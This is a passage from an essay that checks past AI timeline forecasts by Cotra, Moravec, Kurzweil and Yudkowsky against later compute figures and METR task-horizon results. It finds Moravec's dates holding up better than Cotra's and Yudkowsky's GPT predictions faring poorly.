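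METR's results also bear on Cotra's horizons, but less directly than Alexander assumes, because the two measure different things. Cotra's horizon is how long a model waits for feedback during training, while METR's is the length of a task that the finished model can do. A language model gets feedback on every word fragment it predicts and may still learn to complete long tasks, so success on such tasks is a reason to think short-horizon training could be enough. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the anchor with a horizon of seconds must be too low, because AI can already do tasks that take people minutes or hours without being human-level.

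### Moravec's dates in 2026

Moravec's forecasts for human-level machines, which mostly fall between about 2020 and 2040, now look better than Cotra's. They overlap with the range that Alexander reports for 2026. The date of 2028 that some readers find in *Mind Children* has not passed, and neither has 2030, the end of Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence. One of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts, quoted in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, did worse. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. A leading $1,600 graphics card of that year performed about 8 × 10^13 at standard precision, less than a hundredth of his figure.

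Moravec's estimate of the speed needed to run a mind may also prove roughly right. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a model that used 100 billion parameters for each word fragment and wrote a hundred fragments a second would perform about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, twice Moravec's 1988 estimate. This is only a loose confirmation, because the result depends on the assumed writing speed and reasoning systems may run many copies at once.

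Training needs far more computing power. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that takes 100 days requires about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, six million times Moravec's 1988 figure. That is also about 600 times the speed of the factory computer he proposed in 1998 for training robots, which would have needed about 160 years for the same run. On his own price curve, a developer with a fixed budget would have had to wait some fifteen years for a machine 160 times as fast, which could finish the run in a year. AI companies avoided the delay by spending enormous sums. By the mid-1980s, Moravec had stopped expecting anyone to do that. If human-level AI arrives on his schedule, it will be partly because he underestimated both training and spending, and the two errors cancelled out.

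Moravec was also forecasting robots, which he expected to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals evolved them. Language models learned to write and program before any robot could move around a house as well as a small mammal. Even if his date for human reasoning turns out right, machines did not acquire abilities in the order he described.

### Yudkowsky's predictions of 2021

Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a few predictions about AI itself, so he can be judged by the standard he applies to others. He was wrong to doubt mixture-of-experts, which developers now use widely. Gundlach and colleagues credit the technique with doubling efficiency, which algorithmic progress as a whole does about every eight months at the measured rate. Because he avoided mentioning techniques he thought promising, his public examples probably overrepresent ideas he expected to fail.

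In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he also guessed that GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving once it behaved "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". OpenAI did not release GPT-4 for another fifteen months, so he could only imagine how it would perform.

Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction about the GPT approach in its literal form. Cotra's brain-sized model had about 3 × 10^14 parameters, while the largest openly published models of 2025 had about 10^12, and developers have changed the design and training in many ways. The prediction was badly wrong as a guide to what AI companies would achieve by extending the GPT approach. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4 at tasks of about three and a half minutes, and later systems reached at least 16 hours. Some of that improvement came from test-time compute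 and reinforcement learning, which Yudkowsky had not included in his description. Karnofsky was more confident in the GPT design but allowed for decades of further work, and his view has held up better.

Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress held up better. He ridiculed the estimate as an adjustable parameter, and said that even a modest new technique would upset her dates if it cut the compute required by more than half every two years. The measured halving time was about eight months. But he expected the gains to come from different methods, and Alexander thinks they mostly came from improving and enlarging the existing ones. As Alexander reads him, Yudkowsky argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people grew impatient and invented something else. So far the evidence favours the first possibility,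 which Yudkowsky considered less likely.

Yudkowsky's own date is harder to score. He would say only that it was probably well before 2050, because he thought any year he named would be worse than his intuition. His half-serious offer of even odds on 2030 is still open. He never wrote his forecast down, so nobody can check it for errors as Crox and Alexander checked Cotra's. They could find the parameter that was wrong because she had published her numbers and explained where they came from.
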